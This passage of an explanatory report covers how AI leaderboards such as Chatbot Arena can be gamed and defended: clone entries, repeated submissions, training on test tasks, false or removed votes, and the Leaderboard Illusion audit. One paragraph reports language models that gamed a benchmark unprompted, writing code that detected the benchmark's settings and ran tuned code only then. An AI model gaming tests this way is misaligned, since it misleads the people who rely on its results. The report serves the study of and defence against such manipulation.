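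Arena's approach partly avoids this problem by scoring behaviour, but good behaviour is difficult to define well enough. A developer could reduce unauthorised actions by training its model to ask permission before every step, which would improve the score but make the model tiresome to use. Four days after launching the Alignment Index, Arena replaced a related score for how well agents recover from command-line errors. The old version had the same flaw as the user-correction score that Arena changed in September, and many models changed position under the new one. The new version uses a language model as judge, although Arena had reported in September 2026 that such judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

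Critics can also point out that a ranking produces a winner even when every entrant is poor. Anthropic could truthfully advertise first place for safety with a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned its readers, many of whom buy software for businesses, that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Publishing letter grades beside the ranks helps, because a C+ looks unimpressive even in first place. The World Bank's ranking had no such grades, so a government could celebrate rising thirty places without anyone asking whether its regulations were good.

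## Mathematical models of gaming a leaderboard

Without building a better model, a developer can raise its score by entering many copies, resubmitting until one scores well, or training on the test questions. Researchers have used mathematical models to work out when these tactics benefit a developer, given assumptions about votes, costs and what developers want. Such models can show that a ranking's rules reward gaming, but showing that any developer gamed the ranking requires evidence of what developers entered.

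### Why extra entries help

Any score from a limited number of votes is partly luck. Suppose a developer enters N identical copies of a model, and random error typically moves each copy's score up or down by s points, the standard error. A single copy gains nothing from this error on average, but a developer with several copies can point to the highest score, which was probably raised by luck.

If the errors are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the average gain is

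expected gain = s × m(N), where m(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The formula averages all possible values of x, weighting each by the chance that one of the N copies lands there and the other N − 1 fall below it.

With two copies, the higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The errors average zero and the gap averages 2s/√π, so the average gain is about 0.56s, the same as for an issuer choosing between two honest credit ratings.

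| Identical entries | m(N) | Average gain with a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 18.7 |

The first few copies bring most of the benefit, and going from 10 to 20 copies adds only about 3 points. With this standard error, two identical copies would differ by 11 points on average, so the 17-point gap that Singh and colleagues found between their two copies of Aya-Vision-8B is unsurprising.

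The gain is smaller if the copies' errors are correlated, which can happen when that month's voters happen to ask questions that suit the model. If the correlation is 0.5, the gain from ten copies falls from 15.4 points to 10.9 (15.4 × √0.5).

More votes also reduce the gain from entering many variants. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used Arena votes to estimate the gain from 27 entries, the number of private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. With about 163 votes per model, the best entry would gain 45 points on average. With 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch, it would gain only 10. On these figures, a standard error of 10 points corresponds to roughly 800 votes.

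Suppose a developer privately tests ten copies of a model and releases the one with the highest score, which luck has raised by 15 points. A ranker can remove this advantage by discarding the test votes and collecting new ones, whose errors average zero. If the ranker instead keeps the released copy's 800 test votes and adds 2,400 new ones, a quarter of the advantage remains, or nearly 4 points.

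A developer's variants are rarely identical. Suppose their true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten will then look about 22 points better than the average variant, and about half of that difference will be real. Collecting new votes removes only the half that is due to chance. Testing many variants is therefore partly ordinary product development, and a ranker that banned it would also prevent some real improvement.

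Luck can inflate the top score even when every developer enters one model and follows the rules. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks on which two of 173 models had tied for first with 79.2%. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated that the leaders' scores were about 0.9 percentage points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. The overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

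### Clones and the You-Rank-We-Rank rule

Hays and colleagues studied when a developer would benefit from entering clones, meaning identical or nearly identical models, on a leaderboard like Arena. They assume that only first place brings a reward.

A clone changes the developer's chances in two ways, which Hays and colleagues call the "lottery ticket" effect and the "new competitor" effect. The lottery ticket effect is the extra chance of a lucky score, which always helps the developer. The new competitor effect arises because the clone also plays against every other model, and those votes slightly change every model's fitted score. This second effect may help or hurt the developer, but Hays and colleagues prove that it becomes small on a leaderboard with many models and many votes.

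On a large enough leaderboard, entering a clone of a model helps its developer if the model has a real chance of coming first and the developer isn't already certain to win. In the simplest case, ten developers each enter one equally good model, and each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters ten copies instead of one, it holds 10 of the 19 entries and its chance rises to 53%.

To estimate the effect on a real leaderboard, Hays and colleagues took Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, used them to simulate votes, and added one to five clones of each model. They assumed that voters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which favours Arena's method. On the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, a single clone raised some models by about eight places on average. The gains were much smaller on the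 main text leaderboard, where each pair had more votes.

In the simulations, models in the middle of the table gained the most places because they had many close neighbours, while the very best and very worst gained almost none. If only first place is rewarded, a mid-table model that climbs eight places still wins nothing unless it also comes first on a narrower list, such as one for cheap models or open-weight models (those anyone can download). The simulations measured places gained rather than first places won, so they don't show how often a clone would be worth entering.

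The paper's proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, makes each developer commit to an order before the votes come in:

1. Each developer submits its models and ranks them from best to worst.
2. The ranker collects votes and calculates Bradley–Terry scores as usual.
3. If a model scores higher than one its developer placed above it, the ranker lowers its score to match. If it scores higher than several of them, it gets the lowest of their scores.
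4. The ranker orders all models by the corrected scores.

Suppose a developer enters clones A and B and lists A first. If A scores 1,490 and B scores 1,510, B's score drops to 1,490. If A scores 1,510 and B scores 1,490, nothing changes. Either way, the developer's best score is A's, so the second copy can't improve it. The random error in A's score averages zero.

Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes per pair, a developer can gain very little by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. The maximum gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. The guarantee holds whatever order the developers submit, and the ranker doesn't need to recognise clones. In simulations of the new rule, clones brought almost no benefit on average, though a few models still rose by up to about two places through the new competitor effect.

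The ranking's accuracy depends on developers ranking their own models honestly. If they order their models correctly, the correction cannot increase the largest error in the scores. If a developer lists a weak model above a strong one, the rule lowers the strong model's score, and more votes will not fix the error. When Hays and colleagues added random mistakes to the developers' orders, the rule still beat the usual method unless the mistakes were very large.

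Deliberate misreporting is harder to dismiss. A developer may have a closed model that is slightly better than its open-weight one, but a chance at first place only on the open-weight leaderboard. If it truthfully lists the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will also lower the open model's score, so it does better by listing the open model first. The ranker could remove this motive by applying the correction separately within each leaderboard, but then the same two models might appear in opposite orders on different pages. Another version of the rule ignores a developer's order whenever the votes clearly separate two models.

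The proofs also assume that all the models enter the leaderboard at the same time. On a live leaderboard, a developer could enter clones one at a time, placing each new one at the top of its own list, and stop when one scored well by chance. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this loophole. It is serious for Arena, which adds models on most days.

### Repeated attempts and the Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed an earlier defence for contests on sites such as Kaggle, where participants submit answers to a hidden test, see a public score and use what they learn to resubmit. The organisers keep back part of the test for the final ranking, but this does not make the public leaderboard more accurate.

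Blum and Hardt showed that a participant with no skill can climb such a leaderboard. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer. The participant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and then answers each question the way most of those sets did. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages into a large one. On new questions, the participant would still be right only half the time.

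With k submissions and n test questions, the false gain grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder, a leaderboard algorithm, limits this gain by showing a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. Participants therefore learn nothing from small differences due to luck. The Ladder's worst error grows no faster than (log(k)/n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by about 26%, but multiplies √(k/n) by ten.

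In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, Kaggle's usual method produced a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's error stayed small. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard of a Kaggle photo-quality contest from 1,785 real submissions. The top places barely changed, which suggests the Ladder does honest participants little harm. The contest is weaker evidence of the Ladder's value against real cheating, because its public scores had hardly been inflated.

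The simplest version keeps one record per team and assumes nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test must grow in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds to keep the same accuracy. An AI developer that tests variants under hidden names resembles a participant with many accounts, but the ranker knows who submitted each variant, so it could keep one record for the whole company.

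A ranker that adopted the Ladder would hide some small but real improvements. On SWE-bench Verified, a margin of 0.9 points would have withheld some of the record scores of 2025, and some of the models that earned those scores were probably better than the previous leader.

Software can now do the resubmitting, and it may game a test without being asked to. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), three language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, repeatedly rewrote programs and kept each version that scored better on a benchmark. Nobody prompted the models to game the benchmark, yet 30% of the improvements failed to carry over to settings outside it. Some of the programs checked for the benchmark's exact settings and ran well-tuned code only when they found them. A developer that leaves tuning to such a system could get an inflated score without intending to cheat.

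### Training on the test as bribery

Developers can raise a model's rank by training it on a benchmark's own questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as bribery in an election. Each task in the benchmark is a voter that ranks the models by their scores on it. Training a model on a task's test data is like bribing that voter to move the model to the top of its ballot without reordering the others. The developer wants to win with as few bribes as possible.

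The number of bribes a developer needs depends on how the benchmark combines its tasks. In the invented example below, a developer wants model X to rank above models B and C. A model's win rate is the share of rivals it beats on a task, averaged over the three tasks.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80.0 | 100% |
| C | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75.0 | 33% |
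| X, untrained | 40 | 72 | 78 | 63.3 | 17% |
| X, trained on task 1 | 100 | 72 | 78 | 83.3 | 50% |
| X, trained on tasks 1 and 2 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 92.7 | 83% |

Training on task 1 alone puts X first on average score, because its 60-point gain outweighs small deficits on the other tasks. It doesn't put X first on mean win rate, which counts a large win the same as a narrow one. B's win rate falls to 83% because B now loses to X on task 1, but X's is only 50%. To rank first, X must also win a second task, which raises its win rate to 83% and lowers B's to 67%.

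Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the set of tasks that requires the least effort is NP-hard under mean win rate, meaning that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. This gives a benchmark little practical protection, because a developer faces only a few dozen tasks. Ordinary optimisation software can solve a problem of that size, and the researchers used it to do so for thousands of models.

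They used real results from MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. For each model, they calculated the smallest share of tasks it would have to train on to rank first. The table gives the median across models.

| Rule for combining tasks | MMLU (22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 28% | 54% |
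| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tasks. Mean win rate was by far the hardest rule to rig on both benchmarks.

These medians describe a typical model, which on a list of 4,507 is far from first place, but the developers with the most reason to cheat are already near the top. Under the arithmetic mean, about 1.0% of models on BIG-Bench Hard could have come first by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with 0.5% under mean win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. For models near the top, mean win rate has a smaller advantage over the arithmetic mean than it does for a typical model, and pairwise majority may be at least as safe as mean win rate.

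The calculation also assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score on that task and does no damage elsewhere. Real leaked data may help only partly and can make a model worse at other things, so the true number of tasks needed is probably higher under every rule.

A drawback of mean win rate is that it depends on which models are on the list. HELM, a widely used set of evaluations, began with mean win rate but chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly for this reason. A developer might even change the order of other companies' models by entering extra models of its own. Mean win rate could therefore be more vulnerable to clones than average scores are, even though it resists training on the test.

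### Why the race may never settle

Developers can also prepare for a benchmark without using its questions, for example by training on similar material in the same format. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models this as a game. The benchmark's designer first chooses how to run it. Each developer has a model of some underlying quality and then decides how much to spend on training that helps only on this benchmark. The developer's payoff is the reward for its final rank minus the cost of that training.

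They ask whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could do better by changing only its own effort. They show that in any equilibrium, better models must rank above worse ones, because a better model needs less extra training to reach any given score. The developer in last place gets nothing for its effort, so it would stop. The developer above it would then stay ahead without any effort, so it would stop too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the leader. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody trains for the benchmark.

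But that state cannot last if overtaking costs little. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 40 and overtaking the leader costs 10. The developer in second place gains 50 by training a little. The former leader then has a reason to respond, and the race never settles. On this account, the danger is that developers spend endlessly on the benchmark and readers have no stable ranking to rely on, whether correct or not.

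Chen and colleagues write that current benchmarks create games without an equilibrium. Their theorem, however, assumes that a higher place is worth more than the effort of overtaking a neighbour, and they did not measure what any place is worth. It also covers only developers who settle on a definite amount of effort, not those who choose the amount at random.

One proposed remedy is tune-before-test, in which the ranker gives every model the same extra training on the benchmark's type of task before scoring it. Such training brings diminishing returns, so further private preparation then achieves little. This was tried with five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without shared tuning, 18 additional training steps were enough to change the order of two models. After 3,000 shared steps, it would have taken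 at least 384,668 additional steps.

The larger number comes from extending fitted curves to more than a hundred times the training that Chen and colleagues ran, so it shows only that overtaking would take much more training. They also used model size to represent quality within a single family, which avoids the hard problem of comparing different companies' models.

Tune-before-test would be difficult to apply to the best-known models. The ranker would have to pay for the training and, for closed models, get each developer's permission. Chen and colleagues warn that the method may partly measure how well a model adapts instead of how good it was to begin with. The method also requires a fixed type of task, which Arena lacks because its visitors can ask anything.

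### Whether competition makes models alike

Raman and colleagues also treat leaderboard competition as a contest, but the developers in their model want to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible and do not care about rank itself. A small lead therefore brings only a small reward, without the sudden jump in payoff that sustains the race in Chen and colleagues' model. Under suitable conditions, including strongly diminishing returns, the contest reaches a stable outcome. The two papers differ largely because they assume developers want different things. Evidence that college applicants respond to a sorted list suggests that rank itself has value, at least for developers seeking publicity.

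In this contest, each developer divides its investment among abilities such as coding, mathematics and writing. Developers that are good at improving the same abilities tend to produce models with similar strengths, while those that find different abilities easy to improve may specialise. In one example with two developers and two abilities, each developer is four times as effective at improving one ability as it is at improving the other, and puts all its money into the one it improves more effectively. Very different developers can still produce similar models if their investments happen to improve the same mix of abilities.

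The researchers compared these possibilities with Arena scores from March 2024 to September 2026, covering 422 models from 59 organisations. For each developer's best model, they removed the effects of overall strength and category difficulty, leaving its relative strengths in eight categories. Overall, developers were about as similar to one another as random shuffling would make them, but some formed clusters. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's belonged to a different group. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, a relative strength or weakness lasted through every quarter.

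Developers worked on their weaknesses. For every extra 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release improved by about 4.8 points more in that category. This pattern appeared for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. Some of the improvement could be chance, since an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but Raman and colleagues' checks suggest that chance doesn't explain all of it.

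Models became closer in overall performance while keeping some distinct strengths. The gap between the leader and the model in 50th place shrank by 66% between July 2024 and September 2026, and 2.4 times as many developers had a model within 100 points of the leader. Usage on OpenRouter also became less concentrated. The researchers could match 71.3% of OpenRouter's traffic to models on Arena. They do not claim that leaderboards caused any of these changes. Developers read the same research and hire from one another, so their models might have converged anyway.

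Whatever its cause, this crowding makes gaming more rewarding. Near the top of Arena's board, a lucky gain of 15 points could now move a model up many places. Rankers could reduce the reward by publishing groups of models that the evidence can't separate. Xu and colleagues propose this, and their method put 13 of the 173 models on SWE-bench Verified in the leading group. A small lucky gain within that group wouldn't benefit a developer, but a developer whose model was just below the group would still have a reason to try to get it in.

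## Experiments on how few votes can change a ranking

Clones and repeated entries can move a ranking even if every voter is honest. On a vote-based leaderboard, a developer, fan or trader can also cast false votes, choosing a particular model regardless of which answer is better. Researchers have used past voting records from Chatbot Arena to estimate how many false votes it would take to change a ranking.

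### Why the answers are anonymous

Arena's main safeguard is that voters don't know which models they are comparing. Someone who wants to help one model has to recognise its answers first, because blind votes help its rivals as often as they help it. Arena also filters out votes from conversations where a model's name appears.

Anonymity is imperfect because each model's answers have characteristic wording and length. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested 22 models and found that a simple statistical classifier could identify most of them with more than 95% accuracy. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) reports a similar weakness in image models. Developers are best placed to exploit this because they know their own models well. Singh and colleagues, who did not study false voting,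 noted that Chatbot Arena told developers when testing began and which hidden names their models had, which could make manipulation easier.

### Adding votes for one model

Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated an attack on an offline copy of Chatbot Arena with about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker started contests, voted only when a classifier detected the target model, and misidentified models 5% of the time.

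| Change in rank | False votes | Contests started |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

They say the attack takes roughly a thousand votes, but the number of contests is a better measure of the work involved. Each contest pairs two of the 129 models, so any one model appears about once in 65 contests, and the attacker spends most of the time waiting for the target model to appear.

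Models with many genuine votes were generally harder to move. If a model has won half its contests against equally strong opponents, and their scores stay fixed, 100 false wins raise its score by less than half a point when it has 77,509 votes, as one model near the top of the simulation did. They raise it by about 10 points when it has 3,464 votes, the median Messing found at launch. A new model is therefore easiest to push up in the weeks after launch, when its developer most wants publicity.

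### Votes between other models

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can change a model's ranking by voting in matchups that don't include it. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can also change a third model's score.

A small invented leaderboard shows how one vote can change the ranking of two models that weren't part of the contest. Model X has beaten Z in 60 of 100 contests, and Y has beaten V in 60 of 100. Z and V have split their 100 contests evenly, so X and Y have equal scores. One more vote for Z over V raises Z's score by about 3.4 points relative to V's (400 × log₁₀(51/50)). X's wins over Z then count for more than Y's wins over V, which puts X 3.4 points ahead of Y. On a real leaderboard, where each model has thousands of votes against many opponents,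 one vote has a far smaller effect.

Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million historical votes. They write that hundreds of new votes can improve a model's rank, but their main comparison added 20,000, about 1.2% of the total. They count every contest as a vote, so this figure should be compared with the number of contests in the table above, not the number of false votes. With 20,000 votes, an attacker who manipulated every contest raised the target by about ten places on average, while one who voted only when the target appeared raised it by four. The target rose five or six places even if it never appeared. Adding 100,000 genuine votes from other users reduced the gains by about one place at most.

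These targets started at around 92nd place on average, so the result doesn't show that 20,000 votes could put a model first. The attacker in this test also knew every model's name. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the attacker had to identify each model from its answers, and the average gain fell to between three and five places.

### Removing votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many genuine votes they would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. The recalculation confirms any change they report, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader.

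| Data | Removed to change first place | Share of all votes or games |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

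On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 above another. In those votes, the version that moved up had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large influence on the rankings because the Bradley–Terry model assigns them a low probability.

MT-bench was the most stable AI ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest this is likely because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. But it also compared only six models, and the top two, GPT-4 followed by Claude-v1, came from different companies. Two versions of one model are harder to separate than two companies' models, so some of the stability may come from wider gaps between the models rather than from better judges.

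The basketball result means that the top two teams had nearly equal ratings, not that the NBA's results are unreliable. The two versions of GPT-4 also had nearly equal ratings. Outsiders cannot delete votes from Arena, but Arena can when it decides which votes look suspicious, so an honest decision about a few votes could determine which model leads.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compared removing votes with adding and reversing them. In the same set of 57,477 votes, reversing three, removing five or adding nine was enough to change the leader. Huang, Shen and colleagues had needed to remove two, perhaps because the studies made different choices in the analysis, such as how to treat ties. Random changes of similar size barely affected the overall order, so the danger comes from carefully chosen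 votes.

### Careless voters

Visitors can also distort a ranking unintentionally by voting for an answer they have barely read. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models they tracked moved five places.

Ten percent is thousands of times the share that Huang, Shen and colleagues removed, but random votes have less effect because they do not push consistently in one direction. If a model wins 60% of its genuine contests, making 10% of the votes random reduces its share to about 59%, and other models' shares also move towards one half. Closely matched models can still change places by chance. Nobody knows what share of Arena's votes is careless, so the 10% is an assumption.

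Careless votes are hard to remove because a random choice looks the same as an honest choice between two equally good answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking whether a user's votes as a whole agree with other people's, or asking voters to explain their choices. Asking for explanations would discourage careless voters, but probably many conscientious ones too.

### What defences cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. Anastasios Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, was a co-author. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated visitors. To compare defences, the paper breaks down the cost of an attack:

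total cost = accounts needed × cost per account + contests × cost per contest + cost of building the classifier

Without any defences, an attacker would need only one account, and almost the only expense would be about $440 for the classifier. Requiring a login makes each account more expensive. Most honest users already have an email address, so logging in is little trouble for them, but some may stop voting or ask different questions when they are no longer anonymous. A rate limit forces the attacker to use more accounts, but it also restricts honest users who vote a lot. If each account could start only 100 contests, the 45,000 contests needed to move from second to first would take 450 accounts.

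Arena could also ignore votes on repeated questions. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that this would cost an attacker $2.20 per contest, or about $99,000 for the same move. They assumed that each new question needs its own classifier, but Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on unfamiliar questions, so the real cost could be much lower.

Anomaly detection looks for voters whose choices differ from other people's. In simulations, it caught attackers who voted randomly whenever the model they were promoting was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those contests. Arena could expose the second group by publishing slightly altered scores, but every reader would then see a less accurate leaderboard. When Min and colleagues discarded any vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning, their attack still raised the promoted model six or seven places.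 Such a filter also discards genuine upsets, including the kind that decided first place between the two versions of GPT-4, and makes it harder for an underrated model to climb.

Arena now limits how often visitors can use each model and how often they can chat overall, partly to prevent abuse and automated use. In June 2026 Arena announced a daily usage limit for everyone, although it still invites people in its FAQ to vote as often as they like. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena reserves the right to adjust how often models appear for the sake of "leaderboard integrity". The policy doesn't say how Arena detects false votes or whether voters must log in. Keeping the methods secret makes them harder to evade, but it means readers can't judge how well they work.

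TTS Arena, a leaderboard for text-to-speech models, gives more detail. It scores each vote for risk, searches for groups of accounts that favour one model, and silently excludes suspicious votes from its ratings. It also ignores votes on text that visitors typed themselves. This should make models harder to identify, because an attacker cannot choose the text that the models read out. Arena would lose more by adopting that rule, because much of its difference from a fixed benchmark comes from visitors asking their own questions.

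### How many false votes a lead can withstand

Rankers can also wait to announce a winner until the lead is too large for a few votes to reverse. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that moving one model clearly above another, with no overlap between their confidence intervals, took on average 13 times as many changes as reversing the order of their scores. The total can still be small, however. Around 22nd place on Chatbot Arena, an attacker needed to reverse 12 votes instead of one. Huang, Shen and colleagues also found cases in which a model was no longer the sole leader after a few votes were removed, even when the ranking took confidence intervals into account.

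Confidence intervals measure the error from having a limited number of votes, and assume the votes are genuine. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes publishing beside each comparison the number of false votes its result could withstand. Suppose model A has beaten model B by 550 votes to 450. The two could be equally good, with 450 genuine wins each, if someone had forged the other 100 votes for A. Someone who could change existing votes would need to reverse only 50. The published number has to be smaller than these because A's lead may also be partly luck. That number remains valid however often people check the leaderboard, and even if the attacker waits for a close contest and casts all the false votes at once.

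Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. In their simulated attacks, standard confidence intervals wrongly indicated that the weaker model was better 40% of the time after 100 false votes and almost every time after 400. With the new method, this happened about 1% of the time. On the real votes, the rankings of clearly separated pairs could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, while the ranking of the closest of the four pairs they examined could withstand about 200.

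A ranker who uses this protection must sometimes decline to name a winner. When Khosravi and Huo compared all the models at once, they could not tell whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher. A difference that small hardly matters in use, so the lack of a definite order would matter much less to a reader choosing between the two than to a developer hoping to advertise first place.

### Whether anyone has done it

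These experiments all used stored votes, so they show that a ranking is vulnerable, not that anyone has manipulated it. They also could not reproduce all of Arena's live defences. An attack that takes 45,000 contests in a simulation might fail after a few hundred on the real site, or it might succeed slowly if spread over many accounts.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of false votes changing Arena's ranking. In a note in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' paper, Chatbot Arena stated that it was not aware of any attempts. This statement is modest evidence because it dates from early 2025, the site had an interest in appearing secure, and a careful attacker would try to vote like everyone else. Arena could provide better evidence by publishing how many votes it excludes as suspicious and what the ranking would be if it counted them.

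The closest reported case comes from robotics, where *RoboArena* ranks robot-control software using real-world tests by a distributed network of evaluators. In June 2026 Karl Pertsch, one of its maintainers, reported "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*. Members of the robotics community had helped to flag it, and the maintainers changed their procedures in response. Pertsch's announcement did not describe the method, so it is unclear whether anyone submitted false votes or manipulated the tests in some other way.

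## The audit of Chatbot Arena and the dispute over it

A developer can rise on a vote-based leaderboard without false votes if the rules let it choose which results the public sees. In April 2025, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit arguing that Chatbot Arena gave a few large companies this choice and a larger share of its data. LMArena, which ran the site, disputed much of the audit. The two sides disagreed more about how to interpret the numbers than about what had happened.

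### The auditors and their data

The 13 auditors came from Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford, MIT and the University of Washington. Cohere Labs is the research arm of Cohere, a developer whose Command and Aya models competed on the leaderboard. Cohere therefore had something to gain from rules that helped smaller developers. Because Cohere was a competitor, the team also had records that outsiders lacked, such as the questions Chatbot Arena had sent to Cohere's models. According to the conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues, the team learned about private testing by submitting models themselves.

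The auditors describe their data as 2 million contests covering 243 models from 42 developers, although The Decoder reports that co-author Sara Hooker put the number at 2.8 million. About 1.8 million came from old voting records, which the auditors used mainly to see how visitors' questions had changed. They used leaderboard snapshots to see how many contests each model had played. The audit's best-known finding, about hidden models, came from only 5,864 contests, which the team's own program ran on the site between January and March 2025.

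### Counting the hidden models

The program asked both anonymous models "Who are you?" and recorded their answers. Chatbot Arena discarded votes from such conversations, so the question also kept the program from affecting the rankings. As a further precaution, it then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie.

On the main leaderboard, the auditors attributed 27 hidden models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Reka, a small company, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Willison, who already knew that developers previewed models on the site, found the scale surprising.

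Models can be wrong about who made them. LMArena's own experimental systems, for example, said they were ChatGPT or a Google model. Two hidden Nvidia models described themselves as built on Meta's Llama, so another company's modified Llama could have been mistaken for one of Meta's models. Seven of the 27 hidden models attributed to Meta were identified from four answers or fewer. But without those seven, Meta would still have had twice as many hidden models as Google, and LMArena did not contest the count in its reply.

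The three months included Meta's preparations for launching Llama 4, so other developers may have tested just as many models before their own launches. The auditors point to November 2024, when Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th, and Google again on the 21st with a different version. Google's two leading versions within a week suggest that it was testing several at once, but they don't show how many.

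Singh and colleagues called this an "unstated policy" that favoured select developers. LMArena answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. The policy published by LMSYS (2024) let developers test an unreleased model anonymously, see its rating privately and withdraw it, but did not mention testing several at once. LMArena promised to state explicitly in future that developers may do this, which suggests that the old wording was unclear.

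LMArena also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The auditors say Cohere had never submitted hidden variants before their study, so Cohere had access once it asked. The counts cannot show whether other small developers did not ask because they did not know they could or because they had only one model to test.

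### Two pairs of models on the live site

Cohere tried private testing itself. Its test included the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B that scored 1,052 and 1,069, and Cohere had not told Chatbot Arena that they were the same.

LMArena objected that the paper had left out the confidence intervals, which overlapped. A revised version includes them, and they are about 21 points either way. With margins that wide, about one in four pairs of identical models would differ by 17 points or more, so LMArena was right that the difference was ordinary noise. That noise is why the test matters, because a developer that saw both scores could publish the higher one, 1,069, and move its model past four others by luck alone.

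One pair is too few to establish how large this advantage usually is. The margins imply that each copy had only about 1,000 votes. With 3,000 votes each, the number LMArena used in its own calculations, two identical copies would typically differ by about 7 points.

The second pair was two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B. Both had done well on Cohere's internal tests, and each was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena they scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their intervals also overlap slightly, but two equally good models would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

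This pair is evidence that private testing gave Cohere useful information that its own tests had not. It cannot show how much of the 38 points came from voters' preference and how much from luck. Cohere could have found out by collecting fresh votes on both versions.

### How much many attempts are worth

The sharpest disagreement was about a simulation of a developer that tests many variants and publishes the best. The auditors set the variants' average score at 1,200 and calculated how far above that average the best one would score.

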